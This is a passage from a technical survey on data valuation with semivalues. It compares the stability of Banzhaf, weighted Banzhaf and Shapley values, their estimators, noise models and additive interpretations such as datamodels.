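For the first task, they multiplied each example's training loss by its rescaled value. The Banzhaf value gave the highest accuracy on ten datasets and tied with the Shapley value on one. Beta Shapley was best on the other two, Apsfail and CPU. Averaged over all 13 datasets, the accuracies were:

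| Weighting | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Banzhaf | 77.8% |
| Shapley | 76.9% |
| Leave-one-out | 76.1% |
| Equal weights | 76.1% |

The Banzhaf value is consistently ahead, but not by much, and on some datasets its lead is smaller than the standard errors. On MNIST, for example, it scored 74.5% and the Shapley value 74.0%, with standard errors of almost three points.

For the second task, Wang and Jia searched for wrong labels as described in the previous section. They flagged as many examples as there were wrong labels (10% of the set), so the F1 score is also the share of wrong labels found, and flagging at random would score about 0.10. They report that the Banzhaf value performed best overall. It had the highest score on six of the 13 datasets, more than any other value, but its average score was 0.33, lower than the Shapley value's 0.35.

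| Value | Average F1, nine datasets of 200 examples | Average F1, four larger datasets |
|---|---|---|
| Banzhaf | 0.39 | 0.19 |
| Shapley | 0.44 | 0.13 |
| Leave-one-out | 0.11 | 0.13 |

In its best results, the Shapley value scored well above the Banzhaf value, with 0.65 against 0.47 on Fraud and 0.57 against 0.36 on Wind. It also led on CPU and 2DPlanes. Beta(4,1) beat the Banzhaf value on average across the nine small datasets.

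The Banzhaf value beat the Shapley value on all four larger datasets. Training noise could explain why the results differ between the small and larger datasets, because the same 100,000 samples had to cover up to ten times as many examples, leaving less averaging for each. With enough averaging, the Shapley value can benefit from small coalitions, where Kwon and Zou found that wrong labels stand out most. But there are only four larger datasets, and they also differ from the small ones in other ways, such as the type of network used. Even the Banzhaf value found fewer than a quarter of the wrong labels on each of the larger datasets.

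## Weighted Banzhaf values: whether one weighting is always most stable

The safety margin requires no assumptions about the noise, whereas Li and Yu model how the noise varies from one coalition to another. In their model, the most robust semivalue is always a weighted Banzhaf value, but the most robust w depends on the noise. The Banzhaf value, with w = 0.5, is the most robust only when small and large coalitions have equally noisy scores. In their experiments, the most stable w was never the best one for finding wrong labels.

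### A random factor for each example

A full description of the noise needs a covariance for every pair of coalitions, or about 525,000 numbers for a training set of only ten examples. Li and Yu's Kronecker noise model reduces this to three numbers. Each example has two random factors, one for when it is in the coalition and one for when it is out. The error in a coalition's score is the product of the factors that apply. With three examples, the error in the score of the coalition containing only the first example is that example's "in" factor multiplied by the "out" factors of the other two.

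The factors average zero, and those of different examples are independent. The two factors of one example can be correlated. Three numbers, the same for every example, then describe all the noise:

- σ₁₁, the variance of the "out" factor
- σ₂₂, the variance of the "in" factor
- σ₁₂, the covariance between them

The variance of the error in U(S) is σ₁₁ⁿ⁻ˢ · σ₂₂ˢ for a coalition of s examples, so each added example multiplies this variance by σ₂₂/σ₁₁. The correlation between the errors of two coalitions is ρᵈ, where ρ = σ₁₂/√(σ₁₁σ₂₂) and d is the number of examples in only one of the two. Such correlations are plausible when one random seed sets the starting weights for every coalition's model.

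### The formula for the best w

Li and Yu's Theorem 1 requires σ₁₂ to be smaller than both σ₁₁ and σ₂₂. The most robust semivalue is then the weighted Banzhaf value with

w* = (σ₁₁ − σ₁₂) / (σ₁₁ + σ₂₂ − 2σ₁₂)

and with more than three examples it is the only one.

Suppose σ₁₁ is 1.5, σ₂₂ is 0.5 and σ₁₂ is 0. Each added example cuts the noise variance to a third, so larger coalitions have more reliable scores, and w* is 1.5/2 = 0.75. If σ₁₂ is 0.3, w* rises to 1.2/1.4, or about 0.86. As σ₁₂ approaches 0.5, w* approaches 1, the weight that gives the leave-one-out value. If σ₁₂ exceeds 0.5, the formula gives a w above 1, which cannot be a probability, so the theorem needs its condition.

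If the two variances are equal, the formula becomes (σ₁₁ − σ₁₂) / (2σ₁₁ − 2σ₁₂) = ½. The Banzhaf value is therefore the most robust whenever the noise is equally large at every coalition size, even if the errors of different coalitions are correlated. Li and Yu point out that this agrees with the result in *Data Banzhaf*.

### Entropy instead of a safety margin

Li and Yu call a semivalue "most robust" if it has the least worst-case entropy. Entropy here measures how widely the whole list of n values spreads between runs. The three numbers fix the covariances of the errors but not the shape of their distribution, so the worst case is the shape with the most entropy, which is Gaussian. Its entropy grows with the determinant of the covariance matrix of the n values, so the most robust semivalue is the one that minimizes this determinant.

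Wang and Jia's safety margin concerns the order of two examples under any pattern of error. The entropy criterion instead measures how much the values vary, and using it requires knowing the covariances.

For Kronecker noise, a criterion based on gaps between values gives the same w*. The error in the weighted Banzhaf value of example i is

(inᵢ − outᵢ) · Π [(1−w) · outⱼ + w · inⱼ]

where the product runs over all the other examples j. Each bracket has variance (1−w)²σ₁₁ + 2w(1−w)σ₁₂ + w²σ₂₂, which is smallest at w*. (Li and Yu's proof prints a minus sign before the middle term, but their formula for w* requires a plus.) Every other semivalue is a mixture of weighted Banzhaf values, and its error equals the error at w* plus further terms that are uncorrelated with it. So w* gives the smallest error variance for every value and for the gap between any two. With ten examples and the variances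 1.5 and 0.5 from above, the error in a gap is about a third as large at w = 0.75 as it is for the Banzhaf value.

However, the weighting with the smallest error does not always give the most stable ranking, because the true gap between two examples also changes with w. In the four-example game, suppose every score has an independent Gaussian error with a standard deviation of one point. This noise is the same at every size, so w* is 0.5. At that w, b leads a by 0.5 points and the error in the gap has a standard deviation of 0.71 points, so noise reverses the pair in about a quarter of runs. At w = 0.1, the standard deviation rises to 1.16 points, but a leads b by 4.1 points, so noise almost never reverses them.

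Like the Lipschitz constant, the entropy criterion can favour a semivalue just because its values are small, since it ignores the true values altogether.

### Tests with ten examples

Li and Yu first tested the theorem with artificial noise. They trained logistic regression on ten examples from a spam dataset, few enough to compute every value exactly, and added Kronecker noise to the scores. They used variances of 1.5 and 0.5, then swapped them, and varied σ₁₂. The predicted w kept the noisy rankings close to the true one, and the Banzhaf value was not always the most robust.

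This confirms the theorem but not the model, because the noise was generated to follow the model. The noise was also very large. For coalitions of five, its standard deviation was about 0.49, while accuracy ranges from 0 to 1. With noise this large, differences in the true gaps hardly matter.

A second test used real training noise on two datasets, iris and phoneme, again with ten training examples. Li and Yu drew 128 random orders of the examples. For each order, they added the examples one at a time and scored each of the 11 coalitions, from the empty set to the full set, with 128 seeds. They then fitted the three noise parameters to the observed covariances. The predicted w was 0.5255 for iris and 0.5341 for phoneme. On both datasets, it gave the most consistent rankings and the least variable values of the semivalues they tried.

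Both predictions are so close to 0.5 that they provide little evidence about cases where the Banzhaf value should do badly. Choosing the weights this way also takes about 180,000 training runs, while the calculation that uses them needs only 1,024 scores.

### The most stable w on twenty datasets

The larger study used 1,000 training examples per dataset, or 2,000 for the image sets MNIST (handwritten digits) and FMNIST (items of clothing). Li and Yu trained small convolutional networks on the images and logistic regression on the other datasets, making a single pass over the data in each case. They flipped 20% of the labels, allowed 400,000 utility evaluations for each value, and repeated everything with ten seeds. Ranking consistency is the average rank correlation over the 45 pairs of seeds. For the weighted Banzhaf values, they tried 21 settings of w, from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.05.

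Six of the 20 datasets in their main tables show the range of results:

| Dataset | Most stable w | Consistency at that w | Banzhaf | Shapley |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.20 | 0.680 | 0.581 | 0.011 |
| Phoneme | 0.85 | 0.783 | 0.588 | 0.325 |
| 2DPlanes | 0.80 | 0.950 | 0.839 | 0.256 |
| Gas | 0.05 | 0.959 | 0.729 | 0.063 |
| Bioresponse | 0.00 | 0.997 | 0.948 | 0.122 |
| Letter | 0.50 | 0.966 | 0.966 | 0.197 |

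The Banzhaf value (w = 0.5) was the most stable on only one of the 20 datasets, Letter. The most stable w was below 0.5 on 16 datasets and above it on three. Still, the Banzhaf value was far more stable than the Shapley value on all 20, although part of that difference may come from estimating the two values with different methods.

Picking the best of 21 settings after seeing the results exaggerates the advantage over a single fixed setting, because some settings score well by luck. On MNIST, the best w scored 0.680 and the Banzhaf value 0.581, a gap smaller than the first score's standard deviation of 0.120. On covertype, the scores were 0.840 and 0.832. Luck cannot explain the gap of 0.23 on Gas, where both standard deviations are below 0.02, and the gaps on har and texture are similarly clear. So the Banzhaf value is not always the most stable, but how far it falls short is uncertain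 on several datasets.

These results do not show that the noise model explains which w is best. If errors were independent, a w* of 0.2 would mean that the noise variance quadruples with every added example. Over 1,000 examples it would grow by a factor of more than 10^600, which is impossible for a score between 0 and 1. The model can produce a w* of 0.2 at this scale only if coalitions that differ by one example have almost identical errors. This would happen, for instance, if the variance rose by 0.5% with each added example and those errors had a correlation of 0.996.

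Li and Yu did not fit the model to these larger problems, and they acknowledge that they could fit it only for simple utility functions. The results on Phoneme suggest that a fit to a small problem does not carry over to a larger one, since the predicted w was 0.53 with ten examples and the most stable w was 0.85 with 1,000. Another possible reason low values of w often did best is that examples differ more in what they add to small coalitions than to large ones, as a and b do in the four-example game.

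### Stable rankings that find fewer wrong labels

A ranking can be perfectly stable and useless, as an alphabetical list of the training examples would be. Li and Yu therefore also tested how well each value finds the flipped labels, by flagging the lowest-valued 20% of examples. Random flagging would have an F1 score of about 0.20. The averages over the 20 datasets are:

| Value | Ranking consistency | F1 for wrong labels |
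|---|---|---|
| Weighted Banzhaf, best w for each dataset and task | 0.90 | 0.65 |
| Banzhaf | 0.81 | 0.57 |
| Beta(16,1) | 0.39 | 0.47 |
| Shapley | 0.15 | 0.35 |

On average, the more stable values also found more wrong labels, but the w with the best F1 score for finding them differed from the most stable w on all 20 datasets. On 2DPlanes, the most stable w was 0.80, while the w with the best F1 score was 0.05. The Shapley value also had a higher F1 score than the Banzhaf value there (0.41 against 0.35), despite its lower consistency (0.26 against 0.84). On covertype, both had an F1 score of 0.32, although consistency was 0.23 for the Shapley value and 0.83 for the Banzhaf value.

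For finding wrong labels, w = 0.05 was the best setting on 13 of the 20 datasets. The same one of 21 settings would be unlikely to come out best so often by chance, so the objection about choosing w afterwards is weaker here. The result partly supports Kwon and Zou's preference for small coalitions. With 1,000 examples, w = 0.05 puts nearly all the weight on coalitions of roughly 35 to 65 others. Beta(16,1) has a similar average coalition size, about 59, but spreads its weight much more widely, including over the very smallest coalitions. On those 13 datasets, w = 0.05 had an average F1 of 0.61, compared with 0.51 for Beta(16,1) and 0.50 for the Banzhaf value. Beta(16,1) may have done worse because of its wider spread or because of its estimator.

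With w = 0, an example's value is what it adds to the empty set. This setting was the most stable on the Bioresponse and Wind datasets, but it was never the best at finding wrong labels.

A low w also makes the values depend on how the analyst scores small coalitions. In the 100-variable regression from *Semivalue-based data valuation is arbitrary and gameable*, a w of 0.05 would put practically all the weight on coalitions too small for the regression to have a unique solution, so the values would reflect the substitute rule the analyst chose.

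### Choosing w before seeing the results

Li and Yu end by calling for a principled way to identify the best semivalue in advance. In the later *One Sample Fits All*, Li and Yu (2024) make it easier to try many semivalues by storing the scores of sampled coalitions by size, so that an analyst can apply any size weights afterwards without training more models. They still describe the practical approach as computing several candidates and keeping the one that performs best. Li and colleagues (2026) take a similar approach to ranking input features instead of training examples, and report the best of ten Beta Shapley settings for each dataset. The plain Banzhaf value, which has no parameters to tune, beat the best Beta Shapley setting on eight of their 12 datasets.

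*On the Impact of the Utility in Semivalue-based Data Valuation* gives a more systematic guide for a related problem, choosing between two scores such as accuracy and F1. For each coalition size, it measures how closely the examples' average contributions under one score track those under the other. If contributions at different sizes are uncorrelated, the values under the two scores agree most when the weights favour sizes where these average contributions agree closely. On a breast cancer dataset, agreement was high at every size, and switching scores barely changed the Shapley, Beta(4,1) and Banzhaf rankings.

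The same calculation could compare two random seeds instead of two scores. An analyst could train each sampled coalition with both seeds, compute the values for every w and pick the w at which the two rankings agree best. This would find a stable w without assuming Kronecker noise.

Finding a useful w is harder, because Li and Yu could calculate F1 scores only because they knew which labels they had flipped. Someone cleaning real data does not know which labels are wrong. They could flip a few labels at random and tune w to find those, but real labelling mistakes may follow a different pattern.

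Li and colleagues explain that the weighted Banzhaf values are the coefficients in the additive formula that best predicts the utility of a random coalition in which each example appears with probability w. Someone who plans to keep the highest-valued tenth of the data might therefore try w = 0.1, although the formula is fitted to random coalitions and the highest-valued examples are not chosen at random. Tian and colleagues found the Shapley value best overall with their selection method, and they leave the choice of semivalue to future work.

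Even without noise, changing w may not be enough to select good data. In *Unifying and Optimizing Data Values for Selection via Sequential Decision-Making*, Chi, Wu and colleagues (2025) relate the quality of a selection to the curvature of the utility. For utilities with diminishing returns, curvature is the largest proportional drop in any example's contribution when it joins all the other examples instead of the empty set. If curvature is zero, an example adds the same amount to every coalition, so every w gives the same values. But an example's usefulness depends heavily on what the analyst has already chosen when curvature is high, and a fixed ranking can't account for that, whatever w is.

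## How much of the stability comes from the estimator

The robustness theorems for the Banzhaf and weighted Banzhaf values apply to exact values, but most experiments use estimators, which approximate the values from the scores of sampled coalitions. Some estimators average out far more training noise than others. The Banzhaf value's lead over the Shapley value in the experiments probably comes more from its estimator than from its weights.

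### Orders, pairs and whole coalitions

The usual estimator for the Shapley value is permutation sampling, the random-order method that Ghorbani and Zou use. One full ordering of the n examples takes n training runs and gives one marginal contribution for each example.

Kwon and Zou's estimator for Beta Shapley samples every coalition size equally often and works on one example at a time. To get one contribution of that example, it trains once with the example and once without it, then multiplies the difference by n·q(s) to apply the size weights.

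Wang and Jia estimate the Banzhaf value with a different method, which they call maximum sample reuse. They toss a fair coin for each example to decide whether it joins a coalition, train one model on that coalition, and repeat this m times. The estimate for example i is the average score of the coalitions that contain i, minus the average score of those that don't. Every trained model therefore contributes to the estimate for every example.

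Suppose the coin tosses in the four-example game produce the coalitions a, c, ab, bd, acd and bcd, which score 12, 6, 18, 18, 20 and 20.

| Example | Average score with it | Average score without it | Estimate | Exact Banzhaf value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 16.67 | 14.67 | 2 | 7.5 |
| b | 18.67 | 12.67 | 6 | 8 |
| c | 15.33 | 16 | −0.67 | 5 |
| d | 19.33 | 12 | 7.33 | 5 |

Six training runs give estimates for all four examples, but the estimates are poor. Examples c and d are interchangeable, yet c ranks last and d ranks first because d happened to be in coalitions with better examples. The scores are exact, so training noise did not cause this error. If the score for bd were three points too high, the estimates for b and d would rise by one point and those for a and c would fall by one.

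### How many trainings the estimates need

For scores between 0 and 1, Wang and Jia bound the number of trainings needed to keep every Banzhaf estimate within ε of its true value with probability at least 1−δ. The bound is of order (n/ε²)·log(n/δ) when each example is estimated separately from pairs of trainings. Maximum sample reuse removes the factor of n, which reduces the bound to order (1/ε²)·log(n/δ).

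Under the constants in the proof, it takes about 3.9 million trainings to guarantee, with 95% confidence, an error of at most one percentage point for 2,000 examples. The 50,000 trainings used on CIFAR-10 guarantee an error below about nine points, while one image out of 2,000 is likely to be worth a small fraction of a point. The guarantee covers the worst case, so the real errors are much smaller, but the theorem can't show that the ranking is right.

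Data Banzhaf also proves that any estimator needs at least on the order of 1/ε trainings, and describes its own as close to optimal because it needs only an extra factor of 1/ε. The estimator is closer to optimal than this suggests, because some cases require on the order of 1/ε² trainings. Suppose an example raises the score from 0 to 1 in slightly more than half of all coalitions and lowers it from 1 to 0 in the rest. Finding out which effect is more common is like finding out which side a slightly biased coin favors, which takes on the order of 1/ε² tosses when the bias is about ε.

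### Why simple reuse needs geometric weights

Subtracting two averages taken from one pool of coalitions works only if the pool has the right mix. Among the coalitions that contain i, each one of size s must have probability p(s−1). Among those without i, each must have probability p(s). Let x be the chance that any given example joins. A coalition that contains i but not j then has probability x·p(s−1) from the point of view of i, and (1−x)·p(s) from that of j. The two must be equal, so

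p(s) / p(s−1) = x / (1−x)

for every s. The weights on single coalitions must change by the same factor at each step. With four examples, the Shapley weights are ¼, 1/12, 1/12 and ¼, which fail this test.

Wang and Jia derive this condition. The Banzhaf value meets it, and so do the weighted Banzhaf values, with a factor of w/(1−w), although Wang and Jia conclude that the Banzhaf value is the only known data value that does. Li and Yu extend the method to the weighted values by including each example independently with probability w. In a test with 16 training examples and w = 0.8, reuse was clearly more accurate than sampling pairs for the same number of trainings.

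### Training noise under a fixed budget

Of m coalitions drawn with a fair coin, about half contain example i. Let V be the variance of the true U(S) across coalitions and σ² the variance of the training noise. Each of the two averages has variance of about (V + σ²)/(m/2), so the variance of the Banzhaf estimate is about

4(V + σ²) / m

In the worked example, V is about 32 and there is no noise, so the standard deviation is 4.6 points. The error of 5.5 points for a is therefore not unusual.

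If we train once on every coalition, then m = 2ⁿ, and V drops out because there is no sampling. The variance is then 4σ²/2ⁿ, so the exponential robustness of the exact Banzhaf value comes from averaging exponentially many trained models. With 50,000 trainings, the noise contributes 4σ²/50,000 to the variance whether the dataset has 20 examples or 2,000.

Wang and Jia's theorem about noisy sampled estimates doesn't restore the exponential advantage. It includes an added error of γ/2^(n/2−1), where γ is the total noise over all coalitions. Since γ is about σ·2^(n/2), where σ is the noise in a single training run, the added error is about 2σ, although Wang and Jia call it small. The theorem allows for the worst possible noise, so the variance formula is more useful for random seeds.

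The other two estimators use far fewer trainings for each example. A marginal contribution is the difference between two scores, so it has noise variance 2σ². Permutation sampling averages m/n of them, giving 2nσ²/m, and sampling pairs averages m/(2n), giving 4nσ²/m. With the CIFAR-10 experiment's 2,000 images and 50,000 trainings, the noise in one value has these standard deviations:

| Value and estimator | Contributions or scores per image | Standard deviation from noise |
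|---|---|---|
| Shapley, random orders | 25 contributions | 0.28σ |
| Banzhaf, pairs | 12.5 contributions | 0.40σ |
| Banzhaf, maximum sample reuse | 50,000 scores | 0.009σ |

With pairs, the Banzhaf value would have been noisier than the Shapley value. Reuse makes it about 30 times less noisy.

Witter and colleagues point out that reuse also has a drawback. Its error depends on the scores themselves, while the error of the other estimators depends on the differences in score between neighbouring coalitions, which are usually much smaller. If an example added the same amount to every coalition's score, a single noise-free pair of neighbouring coalitions would give its exact value, but reuse would still have the error from V.

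In the CIFAR-10 experiment, this sampling error raised the agreement between runs because all five runs used the same coalitions. An image that happened to be sampled alongside more useful images was overvalued in every run. If every image had the same true value, the correlation between runs would still be about V/(V + σ²), which equals the reported 0.86 if V is about six times σ². The effect is much smaller for permutation sampling, because its runs share the variation in marginal contributions, which is small compared with the noise.

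### Different estimators in one comparison

In their study of 20 datasets, Li and Yu allowed 400,000 utility evaluations for each semivalue, but they used all three estimators. With 1,000 training examples, each example's Shapley value was the average of 400 marginal contributions from random orders, and its Beta Shapley value was the average of 200 contributions from pairs. Each weighted Banzhaf value used all 400,000 scores, except at w = 0 and w = 1, which needed no sampling and took only 1,001 trainings each.

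The gap in average ranking consistency between the Banzhaf value (0.81) and the Shapley value (0.15) therefore reflects the estimators as well as the weights. The same is true of Wang and Jia's finding that rankings settled with fewer samples for the Banzhaf value, estimated with sample reuse, than for the Shapley value, estimated with two other methods.

Comparisons within a family are fairer. All the Beta Shapley values used the same estimator, yet average consistency was 0.39 for Beta(16,1), 0.27 for Beta(4,1) and 0.02 for Beta(1,4), so the weights do matter. Beta(16,1) was also more consistent than the Shapley value, even though its estimator would have about four times as much noise if every run were equally noisy. This is probably because examples differ more in what they add to small coalitions. Comparisons between values of w strictly between 0 and 1 are fair in the same sense.

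### Reuse for every semivalue

The condition on geometric weights rules out only the simplest form of reuse. Li and Yu (2024), in *Faster Approximation of Probabilistic and Distributional Values via Least Squares*, reuse scores for any semivalue by splitting its formula in two:

ψ(i) = Σ [p(|S|−1) + p(|S|)] · U(S) − Σ p(|S|) · U(S)

The first sum runs over the coalitions that contain i, and the second over all coalitions, with p(n) set to zero. The second sum is the same for every example, so the first is enough to rank them. To recover the values, Li and Yu add an imaginary example that never changes any score. Its true value is zero, so its estimate gives the common constant, which they subtract from the other estimates. They don't need it for the Shapley value, because the efficiency axiom gives the total of the values, which determines the constant.

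This method needs on the order of n log n trainings to keep the combined (Euclidean) error of all n values below a fixed level, both for the Banzhaf value and for Beta(α, β) when α and β exceed 1. Sampling pairs needs on the order of n² log n trainings. The Shapley value adds a factor of up to (log n)² to this method's count, which is far smaller than a factor of n.

Witter and colleagues also reduce the error from V. They fit a simpler function f, usually a set of decision trees, to the sampled scores and compute the semivalue of f exactly. They then apply reuse to the differences U(S) − f(S) and add the two results, which is valid because semivalues are linear. To avoid bias, they split the coalitions into ten parts, fit each f to nine of them and correct it with the tenth. The error then depends on how well f predicts U.

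They tested the method on attributing predictions to input features, where computing a score requires one model prediction instead of a training run. With 40 evaluations per feature, the method's average error for Shapley values was one eleventh that of permutation sampling. Their results for datasets with 30 to 101 features also show how much a comparison between two values depends on the estimator. The table gives the squared error divided by the squared size of the true values.

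| Estimator | Shapley | Banzhaf |
|---|---|---|
| Pairs, with every size equally likely | 0.0064 | 0.155 |
| Reuse, with separate samples for coalitions with and without the example | 0.154 | 0.051 |
| Li and Yu's least-squares method | 0.254 | 0.114 |
| Reuse after fitting trees | 0.000089 | 0.000062 |

The Shapley value's error is 24 times smaller than the Banzhaf value's with pairs, but three times larger with the second method. Both errors are tiny and nearly equal with the best method, which was slightly more accurate for the Shapley value on four datasets with fewer features. Li and Yu's method has a good theoretical rate but did poorly at this budget.

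### What the weights still cost

Witter and colleagues also give a general rule for choosing how often to sample each coalition. For the Shapley value, it samples size s in proportion to 1/√(s(n−s)). If every score has independent noise with variance σ², the noise variance of a Shapley estimate is then about

(σ²/m) · [Σ 1/√(s(n−s))]², with s running from 1 to n−1

As n grows, the sum approaches π, so the variance for the Shapley value approaches 9.9σ²/m. For the Banzhaf value it is 4σ²/m. The standard deviation for the Shapley value is therefore only about 1.6 times as large, however many examples there are.

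For other semivalues in large training sets, the sum becomes the average of 1/√(t(1−t)) over the distribution P of the joining probability. This function is smallest at t = ½, so the Banzhaf value still has the least noise, but its advantage is no longer exponential. Applied to the 1,000 examples and 400,000 evaluations in Li and Yu's study, the formulas give:

| Value | Noise with the estimator they used | Noise with reuse for every value |
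|---|---|---|
| Banzhaf | 0.003σ | 0.003σ |
| Shapley | 0.07σ | 0.005σ |
| Beta(4,1) | 0.15σ | 0.006σ |
| Weighted Banzhaf, w = 0.05 | 0.007σ | 0.007σ |
| Beta(16,1) | 0.29σ | 0.010σ |

The last column leaves out the error from imperfect predictions by f. This matters more for the Shapley value, whose sampled coalitions range from very small to nearly complete and so have very different scores. The coalitions for the Banzhaf value are sampled by coin tosses, so they are all about the same size, which keeps V small without any fitting.

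### What a fair test would hold fixed

A fair test of the weights would give each semivalue the same number of training runs and an equally good estimator. It would draw new coalitions for each repetition, so that shared sampling error isn't mistaken for stability, and would check the estimates against accurate reference values.

The tests on ten examples by Wang and Jia and by Li and Yu used exact values, so the differences they found come from the weights. But scoring every coalition equally often is the best way to estimate the Banzhaf value with a fixed budget, and it works poorly for the Shapley value, which depends heavily on a few coalitions. Witter and colleagues come closer to a fair comparison by using the same estimator and budget for every value. They also added random noise to the scores and found their tree-based method particularly resilient. However, their games had at most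 101 players, and the noise was artificial.

This method would be harder to apply to data valuation, because f would have to learn from noisy scores how accuracy depends on which of a thousand examples are present. But even a poor fit might make the Shapley value about as consistent as the Banzhaf value. If training noise caused all the disagreement behind the Shapley value's average consistency of 0.15, the smaller noise in the last column would raise that consistency to about 0.97. If f left unexplained variation with ten times the variance of the noise, consistency would still be about 0.78, close to the Banzhaf value's 0.81.

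## What the values can no longer say about total and group effects

Better estimators can reduce the noise in any semivalue, but they cannot change what the values add up to. This total matters to anyone who uses the values to explain where a model's performance came from.

### A value without a fixed whole

In the four-example game, b has a Shapley value of 7. The full training set scores 24, so b accounts for 7 of the 24 points, or 29%. Its Banzhaf value is 8, but this can't be read as a share of the 24 points, because the Banzhaf values sum to 25.5.

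To find what Banzhaf values sum to in general, count how often each score appears. The score of a coalition S counts positively in the values of its |S| members and negatively in the values of the n − |S| examples outside it, always with weight 1/2ⁿ⁻¹. The total is therefore

Σ ψ(i) = Σ (2|S| − n) · U(S) / 2ⁿ⁻¹

where the sum on the right runs over all coalitions. In the game, the four single examples have scores that sum to 30, each with weight −2. The pairs have weight 0. The coalitions of three have scores that sum to 84, with weight 2, and the full set scores 24, with weight 4. The total is (−60 + 168 + 96) / 8 = 25.5.

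So the Banzhaf total compares coalitions with more than half of the data to coalitions with less than half. The full set is only one of the larger coalitions. With 20 examples, raising its score by one point raises the Banzhaf total by about 0.00004 points and the Shapley total by one point.

The totals can differ greatly in a larger training set. Suppose a model trained on any s examples has an accuracy of 90 − 40/√s percent, and a model trained on no data has an accuracy of 50%. With 1,000 examples, accuracy is 88.7%, a gain of 38.7 points.

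| Value | Sum over all 1,000 examples, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Beta(4,1) | 144 |
| Shapley | 38.7 |
| Banzhaf | 1.8 |
| Leave-one-out | 0.6 |

The Banzhaf total is small because the learning curve is almost flat at 500 examples, where one more example adds only 0.0018 points. Beta(4,1) gives the steep early part of the curve almost four times the weight that Shapley does, so its values sum to more than the maximum possible accuracy of 100 points. A value of 0.01 points is about a quarter of the average Shapley value here, but more than five times the average Banzhaf value and less than a tenth of the average Beta(4,1) value.

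Reporting the total next to the values would help readers judge their scale, but finding the total takes extra work without the efficiency axiom. The Shapley total is the difference between two scores, one with all the data and one with none. Witter and colleagues point out that for semivalues in general, methods that estimate the values by regression usually have to estimate the total as well, which adds error.

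### Sums over smaller groups

Efficiency determines the sum of the values only for the whole training set, not for smaller groups. For four pairs, the table compares the sum of the pair's values with how much the model's score drops without the pair and with the score of a model trained on the pair alone.

| Group | Loss when the group leaves the full set | Score of the group alone | Shapley sum | Banzhaf sum |
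|---|---|---|---|---|
| a and b | 12 | 18 | 14.67 | 15.5 |
| c and d | 6 | 12 | 9.33 | 10 |
| b and c | 10 | 18 | 11.67 | 13 |
| a and c | 6 | 14 | 12.33 | 12.5 |

If one supplier provided a and b and then withdrew them, the score would fall by 12 points. Adding their Shapley values would overstate the loss by 2.67 points, and adding their Banzhaf values would overstate it by 3.5. Efficiency ensures only that the Shapley values of the remaining examples, c and d, add up to 2.67 points less than c and d score together.

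The sum of two examples' Banzhaf values is exactly the average gain from adding both at once to a random coalition of the others. The sum of their Shapley values has no such meaning. Adding a and b together gains 18 points when neither c nor d is present, 16 when only one of them is, and 12 when both are. The average over these four coalitions is 15.5, which is the sum of the Banzhaf values of a and b.

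This works because the scores of coalitions that contain only one of the two examples cancel. U(S ∪ {a}) is added when a joins S and subtracted when b joins S ∪ {a}, and the Banzhaf value gives both steps the same weight. Every other semivalue weights at least some of these steps differently, so the scores do not all cancel. Witter and colleagues call this property 2-efficiency and suggest that it may be desirable when players interact.

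The property holds only for pairs. The Banzhaf values of b, c and d sum to 18, but adding all three at once gains 20 points when a is absent and 12 when a is present, an average of 16.

### The best additive prediction

Adding up the values of the examples in a group treats the utility as additive, as if each example always contributed the same amount. A real utility has 2ⁿ scores, but an additive function describes them with only n numbers, which is why *Least Square Approximations and Linear Values of Cooperative Games* (2016) calls additive functions the simplest approximation. We can ask which additive function is closest to the utility.

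The Banzhaf values are the coefficients of the linear formula, with an intercept, that predicts coalition scores with the smallest squared error averaged over all coalitions. Because this average weights every coalition equally, the presence of one example is independent of the presence of any other. The least-squares slope for an example is therefore the average score with it minus the average score without it, which is its Banzhaf value. *Approximations of Pseudo-Boolean Functions; Applications to Game Theory* (Hammer and Holzman, 1992) studies such approximations in general.

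In the game, the best formula is

1.75 + 7.5 for a + 8 for b + 5 for c + 5 for d

with each term counted only if the example is present. Its mean squared error is 3.69, which leaves about 8% of the variation in scores unexplained. The sum of the Shapley values, without an intercept, has a mean squared error of 10.25, but it is exact for the empty set and the full set. The Banzhaf formula predicts 1.75 for the empty set, which scores 0, and 27.25 for the full set, which scores 24.

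Most of the difference in error comes from the intercept. Adding 2.5 to every Shapley prediction would reduce the mean squared error from 10.25 to 4.00, close to the Banzhaf formula's 3.69. However, the Shapley predictions would then be 2.5 points too high for both the empty set and the full set.

Hammer and Holzman also obtain the Shapley value as a best linear approximation, under different conditions. In the version that Witter and colleagues describe, the formula must match the scores of the empty and full sets exactly, and errors on some coalitions count more than errors on others. In the four-example game, errors on coalitions of one or three examples count twice as much as errors on pairs.

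The Shapley formula is the better approximation for the model trained on all the data, where it is exact, but the Banzhaf formula is more accurate on average over coalitions, most of which contain about half the data.

The weighted Banzhaf values are the coefficients of the best linear fit when each example joins with probability w. *Understanding Influence Functions and Datamodels via Harmonic Analysis* (Saunshi, Gupta and colleagues, 2022) also proves this result. In the game, the predicted loss from removing a and b falls from 15.5 to 9.6 points when w rises from 0.5 to 0.9. The true loss is 12, so moving the fit closer to the full set turns an overestimate into an underestimate.

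### Datamodels

*Datamodels* (Ilyas, Park and colleagues, 2022) tested how well an additive formula predicts the behaviour of neural networks. The formula, called a datamodel, gives each training image a coefficient. It predicts a network's output on one test image by adding an intercept to the coefficients of the images the network was trained on. This output is the margin, the network's raw score for the correct class minus its highest raw score for any other class.

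For CIFAR-10, they trained 300,000 networks, each on a random half of the 50,000 training images, and fitted a datamodel for every test image. On new random halves, the correlation between the predicted margins and the actual average margins was above 0.99. This is partly because the figure pools many test images, some easier than others, but the correlation was also strong for individual images.

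A harder test was to remove groups of 10 to 1,280 chosen images from the full training set, which differs greatly from a random half. The correlation between the predicted and actual changes in margin was 0.96 on CIFAR-10 and 0.90 on a set of satellite images. These correlations show that sums of coefficients can indicate which groups matter most, though they do not guarantee that the predicted amounts are right.

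Ilyas and colleagues used the datamodels to find small groups of training images on which a prediction depends. They studied 300 test images and estimated that for a fifth of them, removing fewer than 40 chosen training images would make the network misclassify the test image on average. When they retrained without each image's chosen group, the network misclassified over 90% of the 300 test images.

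A datamodel's coefficients are exactly Banzhaf values if three conditions hold:

- Each training image joins each sampled set independently with probability ½.
- The fit minimises squared error with no penalty on the coefficients.
- The utility is the output that the datamodel predicts.

Because semivalues are linear, averaging these coefficients over the test images gives the Banzhaf values for the average margin.

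Ilyas and colleagues depart from the second condition by using LASSO, a regression method with a penalty that shrinks the coefficients and sets many of them to zero. With the best penalty, a regression fitted to 10,000 trained networks predicted more accurately than one fitted to 300,000 networks with no penalty.

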